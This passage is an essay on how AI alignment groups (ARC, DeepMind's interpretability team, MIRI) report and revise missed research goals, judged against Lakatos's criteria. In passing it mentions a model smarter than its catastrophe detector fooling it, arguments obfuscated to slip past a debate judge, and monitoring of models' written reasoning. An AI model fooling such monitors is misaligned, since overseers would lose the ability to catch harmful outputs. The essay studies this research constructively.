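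ARC treated the problem as a game. A "builder" proposes a training method, and a "breaker" looks for any possible situation, however unlikely, in which it produces the wrong reporter. One such situation is enough to reject the method. Christiano and his co-authors hoped to find either a method that appeared to work on paper or a test case in which every method they could think of failed and which made them doubt that a solution was possible.

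Researchers at ARC were optimistic about making "significant progress" by the end of 2022, which could mean getting closer to a solution or understanding clearly what made the problem difficult. Paul Christiano, ARC's founder, gave a 50 percent chance that a worst-case solution was possible and a 25 percent chance of major progress within a year that would qualitatively change their picture. Few agendas begin with a date and a probability, but either kind of progress would count, and the forecasters would have to decide what was significant.

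In 2022 ARC changed its approach and began looking for a mathematical definition of a heuristic explanation, an account of why a network behaves as it does. The account would not have to meet the standard of a proof, but software would have to be able to find and use it automatically. Late that year, ARC described how such explanations might solve the diamond problem. Normally the camera shows a diamond because there is a diamond in front of it. A program with an explanation of that normal process could raise an alarm whenever something else produced the same picture. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection.

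In October 2024 ARC published *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*. Eliciting latent knowledge was now one of two central subproblems, along with alignment robustness, which means keeping an AI aligned when it meets unfamiliar inputs. ARC hoped that heuristic explanations would help with both. It was "no longer pursuing" most of the approaches in the 2021 report. ARC reported that the 2022 paper on explanations had made "some early inroads", and that a method for estimating how often small language models produce a rare output had beaten naive sampling but not a direct search for inputs that trigger the output.

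ARC did not say in the overview whether the forecast for 2022 had come true, and this is hard to judge from outside. ARC's picture did change within the year, since it found the approach it still considered most promising in 2024. But neither of the results hoped for in 2021 had arrived, and a new approach is only major progress if it works, and nobody yet knew whether this one would. ARC could have briefly scored the forecast as "unresolved", which is probably the fairest score.

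### A benchmark for explanations

The next progress report, ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), introduced a more specific goal. Suppose developers want to know how often a model will produce catastrophic outputs, and a program can label each output as catastrophic or harmless. They could run the model on random inputs and count the catastrophes, but if the true rate is one in 10¹⁸, they would need about 10¹⁸ runs. But suppose they understand the model well enough to know that a catastrophe requires three independent conditions. If each has a probability of one in a million, they can estimate the three probabilities separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply them to get one in 10¹⁸.

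ARC turned this idea into a conjecture, the matching sampling principle. Averaging m random runs of a model gives an expected squared error of V/m, where V is the variance of the model's output. According to the principle, every type of network has an estimator that does at least as well in about the same time, given a suitable explanation of the particular network. The explanation can't be much longer than the network's description. The estimator must also be "mechanistic", meaning it works from the network's structure and never assumes that unseen inputs behave like those already seen, though ARC has no formal definition of the term.

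The first version of the principle had a loophole, because the explanation could contain the answer. ARC therefore required the estimator to use the same explanation to answer a large family of randomly drawn questions. This made the goal harder to meet trivially, and ARC explained why the change was needed.

ARC reported an algorithm that matched sampling, in theory and in practice, at estimating the chance that a random direction lies on the correct side of many random planes. It believed it had another such algorithm for networks with random weights, and supported this with experiments and a proof sketch. It also reported partial progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer had been trained.

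Eric Neyman, who wrote the report, also admitted that ARC had previously had "no particular benchmark by which to judge our progress". Few research groups say this about their own work. The lack of a benchmark helps explain why nobody had scored the earlier years. It also weakens his claim in the same report that ARC was making conceptual and theoretical progress faster than at any time since he first interned there in 2022, because he is comparing a year that had a benchmark with several that did not. He presents the claim as his own impression and may well be right, but readers cannot check it.

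By this point, the diamond problem had almost disappeared from the discussion. Neyman named two obstacles to training a model against a catastrophe detector. A model smarter than the detector could fool it, which is the diamond problem, and estimating the rate of catastrophes by sampling would be far too slow. He wrote that the first obstacle was mostly out of scope and outlined ARC's answer to it, anomaly detection, in a footnote.

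In 2026 ARC published *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, in which Mike Winer, writing for himself, listed five things that ARC's plan needs. The fifth, anomaly detection, was the only optional one. He wrote that nobody had turned it into a well-defined conjecture, that he could not "even begin to articulate" how it would work, and that it was "mostly on the back burner". In a footnote to *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano, who returned as executive director, wrote that ARC had not spent much time on anomaly detection recently because he expected the main bottleneck to be finding explanations at all.

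ARC's work shows how a goal can move to a subproblem over five years. In 2021 ARC wanted to find out what a model knows. By 2024 it wanted explanations, partly for that purpose, and by 2025 it wanted accurate averages as a test of its explanations. Each step is reasonable, but hardly anyone is working on anomaly detection, which connected the explanations to the original problem. Winer's post never names eliciting latent knowledge, so a reader who started there would not learn that the optional item had been ARC's preferred route to its first central problem.

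By the four questions from preregistration, ARC still revised its goal mostly in the open, though it did not score its forecast. It linked to the 2021 report, described it fairly and said that it had dropped most of the approaches. It proposed anomaly detection before it had any results, but introduced the sampling benchmark in the same post as the first successes against it. Failure on the new benchmark would be much clearer than failure to make "significant progress" was. Most importantly, ARC has never claimed that its work on random networks is what it set out to do in 2021.

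Outsiders can also test some of the work. ARC has launched a public contest to improve on its algorithms for random networks, and its blog links to a critical series by a former researcher, Matolcsi (2025), *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. ARC's newest expectations are also easier to check than an older statement on its website, which said that ARC expected to continue with similar problems until it grew enough to branch out or became "more pessimistic about tractability", which only ARC can judge. In 2026 Christiano listed ARC's most ambitious goals and gave about a 10 percent chance of reaching them before AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. He added that if ARC is going to fail, there is a significant probability that it will find out within six to twelve months. The 10 percent is not comparable with the 50 percent from 2021, which was about whether a different problem could be solved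 at all.

### DeepMind's negative result

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had a clearer failure to report. Like many others, it had worked on sparse autoencoders. At each step, a language model holds its intermediate results as a long list of numbers, x, in which many concepts seem to overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite x as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary:

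x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here the d's are the patterns and the f's are how strongly each pattern is present. Nearly all the f's are zero. Researchers hoped that each pattern would match a concept people could recognise. They usually judged an autoencoder by how accurately it reconstructed x from so few patterns.

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported on whether the technique was useful for a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. They compared it with a linear probe, about the simplest method available, which multiplies each number in x by a learned weight, adds up the results and checks whether the total passes a threshold. Autoencoders had a plausible advantage, because a detector built from a few meaningful patterns might be less likely to pick up on coincidences in the training data.

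The probes outperformed the detectors built from autoencoder patterns. Detectors that used a single pattern could not even fit the training examples. Those that used about twenty could, but they did distinctly worse than the probes on unfamiliar prompts. Training autoencoders specifically on chat data closed about half of the gap. The team concluded that probes took little compute and worked very well, and it deprioritised fundamental research on autoencoders "for the moment".

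It also cited parallel work by Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels, who had published some early results on probing with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* (2025), they wrote that their results were now "substantially more negative". They had repeatedly seen an SAE do well, then looked harder for a strong baseline and found that the advantage disappeared. This discouraged them because they had "really wanted SAEs to win". The paper behind the post, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), matched SAEs with simple methods even on tasks where SAEs had first looked promising, such as spotting spurious correlations and poor-quality datasets. Two members of the DeepMind team co-wrote the paper, so the two sets of results are not fully independent.

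Here the researchers changed the baseline in a way that made their own results look worse. The change also affected older results, because if a simple method does just as well on a task, earlier successes on that task are weaker evidence for the complicated method than they seemed at the time. Researchers who wanted to protect their record could have kept reporting reconstruction accuracy.

The March report revised the team's goal openly, stating the question, the result and what the team would do differently. The team made a larger change that December, when Neel Nanda, Engels and colleagues published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It had been moving away from ambitious reverse-engineering, the attempt to work out in detail how a network computes its answers. Nanda and his colleagues wrote that they were disappointed by the progress of this work, including their own. The team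 would now choose problems that matter directly for making advanced AI safe, use whatever method worked, and measure its progress on concrete test tasks.

The team named the old goal and gave a reason for dropping it, so this too is an open revision, although "disappointed" is less exact than the verdict on autoencoders. It is hard to say whether the new goal is easier. Each project can now fail a test that an outsider can run, which is stricter than asking whether the researchers understand a network better. But a team that can choose any useful problem and any method will probably have some success to report each year. To hold the team to its new standard, readers will have to look at the tasks it chose before it knew the results.

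ARC and DeepMind faced a similar difficulty because people have not managed to explain large networks in full. DeepMind's team largely gave up on full explanations. ARC still aims for them but no longer requires that a person be able to read them, since only the estimator has to use them. Being open about a change doesn't settle whether it was wise, and at most one of these can have been the better choice.

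### Lakatos on good and bad changes

The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos proposed a way to judge changes made to a theory after a prediction fails in his 1970 essay *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*. He observed that scientists rarely drop a theory because of one failed prediction. They protect a "hard core" of central assumptions and adjust the less important ones. He called a research programme progressive if the adjustments predict new facts and some of those predictions come true, and degenerating if they only explain away past failures.

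Astronomers twice defended Newton's laws against an awkward observation by proposing an unseen planet. When Uranus strayed from the orbit the laws predicted, they proposed a planet to explain it, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to the predicted position. When Mercury also strayed, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, which nobody ever found. Both proposals made a new prediction. If astronomers had then declared Vulcan invisible, that would have been a degenerating change.

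ARC's hard core is the belief that every regularity in a network's behaviour has an explanation. Winer writes that when a heuristic argument fails, there is a more sophisticated argument that would make sense of the failure. By itself, this belief is compatible with any bad result, because ARC could always say that nobody has found the right explanation yet. The matching sampling principle improves on this by specifying how accurate and fast an estimator has to be. But the claim is only that such an estimator exists, so failing to find one doesn't refute it. Christiano's six to twelve months therefore matter, because they give readers a time after which continued failure should count.

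The principle has also led to new results. ARC extended the method it developed for random planes to random logical formulas and to the permanent, which is computed from a table of numbers and is usually very hard to calculate. Lakatos would probably call this progressive. But these successes concern random objects, while alignment depends on networks whose structure comes from training. Winer admits that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem about identifying such structure, and says that continued failure there would be "a huge red flag". The programme has been progressive as mathematics, but it is too early to say the same about alignment, where anomaly detection has not yet produced a prediction that could fail.

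The criterion fits DeepMind's team less well, because the team largely abandoned its hard core instead of protecting it. The researchers who still defend sparse autoencoders are a better test. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2026) that the negative results come from tasks involving known concepts, such as harmful intent, for which researchers can label examples and train a probe. They think autoencoders are especially powerful for discovering concepts nobody thought to look for.

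This distinction might be a degenerating change, since it sorts already known results into two groups and keeps the good ones. But it also implies that autoencoders should beat strong baselines on new discovery tasks, which anyone can test. It seems promising to me only if someone runs those tests and the baselines are as strong as the ones that removed the earlier gains.

Paul Feyerabend objected that Lakatos's criterion can't guide scientists' decisions without a time limit, because a degenerating programme may always recover. Lakatos agreed that programmes can recover, and thought scientists could rationally stay with one that was doing badly as long as they did not deny its poor public record. For yearly updates, this means an author may continue a programme after missing several goals, but should list the missed goals.

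### When the old question was a bad one

Some goals should be dropped because the question behind them makes no sense. In the 1880s physicists tried to measure how fast the Earth moves through the ether, the substance they thought carried light. Holding them to that goal would have meant building ever more precise instruments to measure something that doesn't exist. Christiano and colleagues expected similar trouble in alignment theory, writing in 2021 that many of its questions would probably turn out to be "subtly mis-posed".

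An author who has missed a goal has a reason to find fault with the question, so this defence needs evidence. The best evidence is a flaw that other people can check, such as a contradiction in the question or a way to reach the goal without achieving its purpose. The flaw should also be one that would have mattered if the result had been good. Marsh's discovery that planted lies are stiffly phrased meets this standard, because it would have undermined a score of 95 as much as one of 55. The defence is stronger if the new view also explains why the old attempts failed, as Einstein's theory of relativity did for the search for the ether.

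There is now evidence of this kind against the old measure of success for sparse autoencoders. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test on artificial data whose true features were known in advance. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of those features, even though they accounted for around 71 percent of the variation in the data. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct its input fairly well and still miss nearly all the features it was meant to find. Anyone who had promised better reconstruction would have been right to drop that goal, even after meeting it. The result is also a problem for Peng and colleagues, because a tool that misses most features will miss most of the unknown ones too, though the few it finds might still be useful.

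None of this shows that asking how networks compute their answers was a mistake. DeepMind's team gave slow progress as one of its reasons for leaving that question, and a good question can be too hard to answer for now.

ARC has not called its original problem badly posed either, although it could have looked for grounds to do so. Christiano and his co-authors had no formal definition of what a model "knows", and they did not expect one before the problem was solved. If the game had kept ending in arguments about whether a model really knew that the diamond was gone, that would have been a sign of a badly posed question. But in 2021 they reported that every method they had tried failed in cases where nobody would dispute what the model knew. ARC's stated reason for postponing anomaly detection is that explanations have to come first, which treats the old question as sound but premature. To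 support that view, ARC would need to explain some trained networks and then use those explanations to state precisely what counts as an anomaly.

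## When the result is described as deconfusion

ARC has put off the question of what a model knows until it has better explanations. MIRI thought that most of the field was trying to answer questions it could not yet ask properly, and for several years MIRI worked mainly on making the questions clearer, which it called deconfusion. The word is open to abuse because almost anyone can claim to be less confused after a disappointing year.

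### What MIRI meant by the word

In *2018 update*, Soares (2018) described deconfusion as work that lets people "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example is a ten-year-old who hears that eight plus infinity is still infinity, subtracts infinity from both sides, and concludes that eight equals zero. Soares thinks the best mathematicians of 1700 were not much less confused about infinity. Georg Cantor and others later developed concepts that avoid such mistakes, which students can now learn without being as clever as Cantor.

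Soares argued for putting deconfusion before engineering by comparing AI development to evolution. Evolution produced human intelligence without any understanding of it, so developers may be able to reach AGI by trial and error too. But evolution selected people for spreading their genes, and people ended up wanting ice cream and using birth control. Developers who train a powerful AI to pursue one thing may likewise get an AI that pursues another. Preventing this would require a precise account of what it means for a system to "optimise" for something and for people to "aim" it. Soares admitted that he had to be careful to avoid nonsense when explaining either word.

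Nobody fears that the chess computer Deep Blue will take over the world, however fast its hardware, and the obvious reason is that it only reasons about a chessboard. This suggests that the danger begins when a system reasons about the real world, which is hard to define. A hunter-gatherer who thinks the forest is full of spirits has a badly mistaken picture of reality, yet he is reasoning about the real world and Deep Blue is not. Soares could not say exactly what the difference was, and so could not precisely state one part of the alignment problem. MIRI compared the field's position to planning a Moon landing before anyone had calculus or Newton's laws.

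Engineers have sometimes built useful technology before they understood it. They ran steam engines for more than a century before thermodynamics explained them. But when a boiler exploded, other engineers survived to learn from it, whereas MIRI expects that a failure with AGI could kill everyone. Whether deconfusion has to come first therefore depends a good deal on how many mistakes people can survive.

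### MIRI's record from 2017 to 2024

MIRI announced in *2017 Updates and Strategy* (April 2017) that its senior staff expected AGI somewhat sooner than before. It planned to explore new research directions and to keep that work private at least until late 2017, partly in case the results also helped people build AGI faster. That December, MIRI (2017) set a goal of hiring around ten research staff, mostly software engineers, over two years. It warned donors in a footnote that with experiments, "most things tried don't work".

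Soares outlined the new programme in November 2018. Its most ambitious part was a search for an alternative to gradient descent, the method that trains today's neural networks by adjusting their settings a little at a time. MIRI wanted a method that would be as widely useful but would produce systems people could understand and align. Programmers would build software, much of it in Haskell, to test the researchers' intuitions. Soares wrote that MIRI valued results for the deconfusion they brought, not for their engineering power, and that "none of us expect this research to die soon". In the same post he announced that MIRI would keep most of its results private by default.

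A year later, MIRI (2019) asked donors for $1 million. It had added eight of the roughly ten researchers, with a ninth due in February, and hoped to add about ten more by the end of 2021. It remained "excited" about its research directions. Soares described progress as steady but slower than he had expected. He expected exciting results on core problems "reasonably soon".

In December 2020, MIRI (2020) published Nate Soares's verdict that the project had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. Soares was unsure whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard, or the underlying theory was flawed. Some staff left, and others tried to rescue parts of the work. MIRI held no formal fundraiser that winter, saying it had already received strong support and wanted firmer plans before making its case.

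The verdict covered only the programme that MIRI had begun in 2017. MIRI was not scaling back agent foundations, its older and more mathematical study of how agents reason and make decisions, though some readers thought it was giving that work up. In its next strategy post, in January 2024, MIRI reported that the agent foundations team had stayed the same size in 2021 and 2022. It also quoted the 2020 verdict in Soares's words. MIRI now thought that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and it ranked policy and communications above research. Lisa Thiergart, a member of MIRI's staff, disagreed in a footnote, arguing that research was still what MIRI was best placed to contribute.

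This is a good report of a missed goal by the four questions from preregistration. MIRI quoted its 2018 description of the programme, said what had become of it, and did not substitute an easier goal. Its explanation was less complete, because Soares offered three possible causes in 2020 and MIRI still did not say in 2024 which was responsible. Readers learned that the programme had stopped and roughly why its leaders lost hope, but little about what the leaders had learned from the work.

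MIRI's hiring target was the easiest of its goals to check, and MIRI nearly met it on time, but donors could not tell from this whether the research was working.

### Did MIRI relabel a failure?

A researcher who fails to build something can claim afterwards that the real purpose was to become less confused. MIRI instead declared deconfusion as its goal while it was still hopeful, and when the programme failed, it did not defend the work by saying it had learned a lot. In its 2020 update, it wrote that its "recent concrete progress toward understanding" how to align very powerful AI had been disappointing, so it counted insufficient understanding as part of the failure.

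The 2019 fundraiser comes closest to supporting the charge. Soares had expected exciting results by then and did not have them. He described feeling less confused each week than the week before, and he linked this to what he had written about deconfusion. For example, researchers would notice that order theory, a branch of mathematics about how things can rank above or below one another, was the right tool for three problems that had looked unrelated. Soares treated deconfusion as something he had to get through before the results, not a substitute for them, though his account could easily be read as consolation. He wrote that he was disappointed by how much time had "instead been spent on deconfusing myself".

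His forecast was the bigger problem. He felt less confused every week, so he expected good results before long, but within a year he had lost hope in the project. Feeling less confused seems to be a poor guide to progress, even for the person who feels it.

Claiming better understanding after a failure can also be legitimate. In a newsletter about the 2020 update, MIRI quoted Beth Barnes of OpenAI on debate, a method in which AI systems argue about a question in front of a human judge. The full argument for a hard answer may be far too long for the judge to read, so researchers had hoped that the debaters would find any flaw and the judge would have to check only small parts. Barnes reported that this hope may fail for large arguments. If one step in a million is wrong and neither debater can find it, a judge who checks steps at random will almost certainly miss it too. She called this the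 obfuscated arguments problem, and said people could still trust arguments that are small enough to search and those that stay correct unless many of their steps are wrong. She stated the original hope, why she doubted it and what remained of it, and readers can check her reasoning.

Researchers in agent foundations expect to find formal definitions of certain concepts. *Deconfusion*, a page on a wiki about the field, says that "this work hasn't succeeded yet because we are still very confused". This explains little, because being confused here mostly means not having the definitions. The same sentence could be written just as easily if no such definitions existed. A research programme that attributes every failure to remaining confusion is degenerating in Lakatos's sense.

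### How to check a claim of deconfusion

Suppose Marsh's detector fails, and she writes that she is now "much less confused about what it means for a model to lie". Four kinds of evidence could show that she is less confused.

- She could prove a theorem about lying that nobody was able to state before.
- Other researchers might change their question. They used to ask whether a model lies, and now they ask separately whether it represents a statement as false and whether it is trying to make anyone believe it.
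- Her new concepts could lead to a prediction, such as that the detector will raise false alarms whenever a model writes fiction. Then somebody tests it.
- She could name a mistake that she used to make and no longer does, such as counting a fictional character's false statements as the model's lies.

Of these, a correct prediction is probably the least likely to come from luck or fashion. A theorem is easy to verify but may be about something nobody needs, which was Soares's complaint about Wentworth's infinite lists. A new question may become popular because respected people are asking it.

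Named mistakes are the best evidence of deconfusion when the people who made them agree that they were mistakes. Soares recalled that in 1998 serious thinkers, including colleagues of his, said things about AI that now sound confused, such as that an AI clever enough to kill everyone would also be clever enough to see that it shouldn't. MIRI's history supports him. Its founders set out in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky then decided that he had been completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. That change of mind is good evidence that a confusion has gone, because it reversed the organisation's purpose.

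The check works less well on opponents' views. In 2018 the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that an AI intelligent enough to cause a catastrophe would also understand the nuances of its instructions. A MIRI researcher might call this confused, but Pinker presumably considers it an argument, and calling it confused does not answer it.

Adam Shimi, writing on LessWrong in 2021, suggests also testing whether the new concept helps with the purpose for which people wanted to remove the confusion. He thinks there is always such a purpose, which he calls the application. Marsh might need a definition of lying that a program can apply, while a lawmaker might need only a list of clear examples. Shimi also lists symptoms of confusion. People contradict themselves, switch between two meanings of a word without noticing, or argue for a long time without finding out exactly what they disagree about.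 Marsh could write down such symptoms at the start of a project and look for them again at the end.

Shimi applied the test to himself. He had planned to call a post "Deconfusing 'Deconfusion'", but he dropped the title after talking to Soares because his account had not yet made deconfusion any easier to do. He lets anything count as an application, including curiosity, which weakens the test. If Marsh was just curious, only Marsh can say whether the new concept has helped.

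### Logical induction

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, was Soares's main example of what deconfusion produces. It concerns uncertainty about mathematics. Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows everything that follows from its beliefs, so the reasoner must give every provable statement a probability of 1. But someone who hasn't calculated the trillionth digit of π would sensibly give a probability of one in ten that it is a 7. Soares wrote that a few years earlier nobody at MIRI could have written down a theory of how to assign such probabilities well.

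Garrabrant and his colleagues treat probabilities as prices. A ticket pays $1 if a mathematical statement turns out to be true and nothing if it turns out to be false. The reasoner's probability for the statement is the price at which it will buy or sell the ticket. A trader is any reasonably fast program that decides what to buy and sell based on the prices so far. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited amount.

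Suppose the reasoner keeps paying 20 cents for tickets that pay $1 if the next digit of π is a 7. A trader sells it 1,000 of them, for digits that neither has calculated yet, and collects $200. As far as anyone has checked, about a tenth of the digits of π are 7s, so the trader pays out on about 100 tickets and keeps $100. The trader can repeat this forever, so the reasoner is not a logical inductor. The trader's profits stop only once the price settles near 10 cents.

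The main theorem is that a computer program can meet this standard. The program's probabilities may contradict one another at first, but they become consistent in the long run. It also learns to assign high probabilities to certain regular kinds of statements before it finds their proofs, much as mathematicians do.

Logical induction easily passes the theorem check. It also shows why it is a mistake to demand that a reasoner's probabilities be perfectly consistent at every moment. No reasoner with limited time can meet that demand, and logical induction replaces it with one that a program can satisfy. The result also changed some of MIRI's questions. By April 2017, its decision theorists were using probabilities, including those of logical inductors, in problems where they had previously used proofs. The effect outside MIRI was much smaller. Soares acknowledged that machine-learning researchers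 were not using the theory, and that most people in AI safety looked at MIRI "kind of funny" for being excited about it.

Logical induction does worst on prediction. Its guarantees cover what happens eventually but not how long it takes, and the known algorithm is far too slow to be useful, so the theory predicts nothing about any existing AI system. Soares replied that it was never supposed to have practical uses and that the point was "just deconfusion". That seems a fair description, since logical induction made one old question much clearer, but this doesn't show that it will ever help anyone align an AI.

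### Embedded Agency

The second example, "Embedded Agency" (Abram Demski and Garrabrant, 2018), is a long exposition of problems with no central theorem. The usual mathematical model of an agent resembles a person playing a video game, who sits outside the game, sees the screen and presses buttons. Nothing in the game can reach into the player's head. An AI in the real world, however, is part of the world it acts on. In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, Rice and Manheim (2022) trace the disputes over this kind of research. They quote a supporter who says this research aims to drop assumptions such as that the agent and its environment affect each other only through simple, known channels.

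Demski and Garrabrant's work divides the resulting problems into four groups.

- Embedded world-models: an agent smaller than the world cannot hold a complete model of it, and the model has to include the agent itself.
- Decision theory: the agent has to compare actions that it will not in fact take.
- Robust delegation: the agent, or a person, wants to hand a task to a more capable system and still be able to trust it.
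- Subsystem alignment: parts of a system may end up working against one another.

A standard puzzle shows why the second group is hard. An agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note. It knows its own program and chooses by looking for proofs about what each action would bring. In formal logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. So if the agent is going to take the $5, the statement "if I take the $10, I get nothing" is true. An agent that finds a proof of this statement will take the $5, which makes the statement true. Mathematicians can show that such a proof exists for some agents designed this way. The decision is absurd even though every step of the proof is valid. The mistake is to treat the "if" in "what would happen if I did this?" as a logical "if". A player outside the game doesn't have this problem, because they don't have to prove things about their own next move.

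"Embedded Agency" therefore helps readers name mistakes, and it has also changed the questions that some researchers ask. In 2020 MIRI named two pieces of work as its most interesting public research of the year. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames derive the boundary between agent and environment from how someone chooses to divide up a situation, instead of taking it as given. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism deals with reasoners whose hypotheses may not include the true world. Both are formal attempts to address problems that the older model hid. But people at or close to MIRI did this work, and MIRI itself praised it, so it is weak evidence that the new questions have helped anyone else. Rice and Manheim wrote that none of the academic disciplines related to this research had embraced or fully evaluated it.

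The new categories also made MIRI's earlier forecasts harder to score. Each year MIRI predicted how much progress it would make in several areas, from 1 for "limited" to 5 for "sizable", and later rated what it had achieved. When Garrabrant took over the forecasts in 2018, he sorted the research into his four groups and a fifth for everything else. MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) gives the 2016 figures under both the old and new categories. Robust delegation absorbed most of three older areas, including Vingean reflection, the study of how an agent can trust a successor whose reasoning it can't follow in detail.

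| Area | Predicted for 2016 | Rated afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Vingean reflection | 1 | 4 |
| Error tolerance | 3 | 1 |
| Value specification | 3 | 2 |
| Robust delegation, the new category | 3 | 4 |

Under MIRI's new categories, misses of three points, two points and one point became a single miss of one point. MIRI explained this itself, wrote that the original forecasts "should count as multiple prediction failures", and printed the old categories next to the new ones. In the old categories, 8 of its 15 forecasts for 2015 to 2017 matched the later rating exactly. Of the other seven, some were too high and some too low.

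Real deconfusion often gives researchers a better way to divide up a subject. Last year's forecasts then no longer fit, and the record may look better or worse for reasons unrelated to the work. MIRI's solution is to score the old forecasts in the old terms, which requires one extra table.

### Objections to deconfusion as a goal

Rice and Manheim found that supporters of MIRI's approach had defended it with several arguments, which they had not always distinguished. Some expected only to become less confused. Demski thought that researchers would eventually be able to build agents from the ground up, and Wentworth wanted a theory that could predict how any agent would behave. Anyone scoring the work has to know which of these was the goal, because a result that makes researchers less confused may hardly count as progress towards a theory that predicts behaviour.

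Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubts that the modest aim is enough. People can build several layers of theory on a precise one, as engineers did in going from Newton's laws to orbits to spacecraft. A rough theory works more like an analogy and fails after one layer. Shah expects MIRI's theories to remain rough, which would leave too many uncertain steps between "less confused" and a safe AI. Daniel Dewey, who worked at the funder Open Philanthropy, thought that even a precise theory might not help. He pointed out that Solomonoff induction is an exact account of ideal learning but does not seem to have been applicable to real AI systems.

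Richard Ngo accepted that deconfusion is valuable but argued that work on machine-learning systems can produce it too. The tests of sparse autoencoders support his argument, since they corrected a mistake about what good reconstruction shows. In 2017 MIRI shifted towards software and experiments, which was closer to the approach Ngo defended, although MIRI was not mainly studying neural networks. The failure of that shift does not settle the dispute, since Soares could not tell whether the theory or the execution was at fault.

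One reader criticized Soares by his own standard. In a comment on Bensinger's *On MIRI's new research directions* (2018), which linked to the update, he argued that MIRI used "optimization" both in the mathematical sense of finding the highest or lowest value of a function and to describe an agent changing its surroundings to suit its preferences. He thought that these had little in common and that conflating them made MIRI's problems more confusing than necessary. Soares had already conceded that he was confused about the word. If the reader was right, separating the two senses would itself be a small piece of deconfusion.

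### Why outsiders cannot score private results

Soares gave serious reasons for keeping research private. Some insights are like interval arithmetic, which tracks the largest possible error in a calculation. It makes calculations safer but not faster, so publishing it carries no risk. Others are like probability theory, which turned out to be central to modern machine learning. He thought nobody could tell beforehand which kind a new idea would be. MIRI's researchers also reported that they thought more freely when they knew that nothing they said would be repeated outside the room.

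He also expected substantial drawbacks. Other researchers would benefit less from MIRI's work, and donors would find it harder to judge whether it was worth supporting. Another reader of Bensinger's post, who was planning a dissertation on related problems, said it would be frustrating to duplicate insights MIRI already had, though he understood the reasons for the policy.

Outsiders cannot check a claim of deconfusion while the result stays private, because they cannot read the theorem, take up the question or test the prediction. In November 2018 Soares wrote that he had found a solution to the original version of the tiling agents problem, which is about how an agent can trust successors that reason much as it does. He promised a paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually". Until readers have the paper, they can record the claim but can't credit MIRI with a result.

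MIRI's published work is not a fair sample of its research. MIRI released results only after deciding that there was a good reason to, and it warned in 2020 that its public work was "unrepresentative of our research as a whole". Logical induction came out before the 2017 programme began, and "Embedded Agency" belongs to the older agenda. Even if both do well on the checks, they give almost no evidence about the programme that failed.

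MIRI's numerical forecasts left out research it did not expect to publish soon. Its largest project therefore had no public score, even though a score from 1 to 5 would have revealed no technical details. Soares also wrote that MIRI had models of "what sorts of short-term feats indicate progress". Each year, MIRI could have reported how many of those feats it had expected and how many it had achieved, without describing them.

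Without such figures, outsiders could judge the research only by the tone of the updates. In 2018 nobody at MIRI expected the research to end soon, in 2019 Soares expected results reasonably soon, and in 2020 he called the project largely a failure. A donor reading the 2019 fundraiser could see that progress was slow but could not tell how close the leaders were to giving up. Outsiders cannot verify the admission of failure either, though it is easier to believe than the earlier optimism because MIRI had strong reasons to want the project to succeed. The admission is good evidence that Soares and Yudkowsky lost confidence in the programme, but much weaker evidence that nobody could have made the approach work.

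## Agendas that ended without a closing report

MIRI told its readers in 2020 that its main programme had largely failed. Many researchers say less when an agenda ends. They post less often, take another job or start describing different work, and a reader who looks for what happened to the old goal finds nothing. Calling these cases "silent abandonment" implies that no public statement about the ending exists, and a reader who has looked in only a few places can easily be wrong about that.

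### What a reader has to show

Suppose Marsh last wrote about her lie detector in December 2023, and by late 2026 a reader suspects she has abandoned it. The reader needs four things to support that suspicion.

- A goal that Marsh stated in public. If she only ever said that lie detectors were interesting, she had nothing to abandon.
- Her last known output on the detector, with its date.
- A long enough period without further work. One year is too short, because plenty of research takes longer than that to produce anything. Two years seems a fair minimum.
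- A documented search for a closing statement. The reader should go through Marsh's posts, her comments under other people's posts, her interviews, her employer's newsletters and old copies of its website, and write down where and when they looked.

The reader should then ask Marsh. She may reply that she is still working on the detector or that she explained the ending somewhere the reader missed, though a private reply is not a closing report. Even a thorough search supports only a limited claim, such as "no closing statement found by October 2026".

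Five other situations can look like silent abandonment to outsiders. Arb Research, a small research company, has published a survey of active agendas each year since 2023, and these surveys contain examples of most of the five.

- Other people have taken over the work. In 2023 two researchers at Anthropic were working on getting models to reason in readable English, so that overseers could check the reasoning. A year later the survey's compilers knew of no new public output from that agenda. By 2025 they listed 17 outputs on monitoring models' written reasoning, from a group that included researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.
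- A company has absorbed the work, and its staff now describe it as part of a product.
- The work continues in private, as MIRI's did. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had an unpublished interpretability agenda in 2023. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) includes a public description of one.
- The researchers have paused. ARC has put anomaly detection on the back burner, but it has not given it up.
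- They announced the ending somewhere obscure. Alex Altair, who works on the mathematics of agency, commented under the 2024 survey that he now called his project Dovetail, a name "not publicly written anywhere yet". Anyone searching for the old name could have missed the only notice of the change.

A researcher's move can cause the same confusion. The 2024 compilers listed David Krueger's Cambridge lab in the Graveyard, their list of inactive work, but listed his lab at Mila, a research institute in Montreal, as active.

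### A rough count

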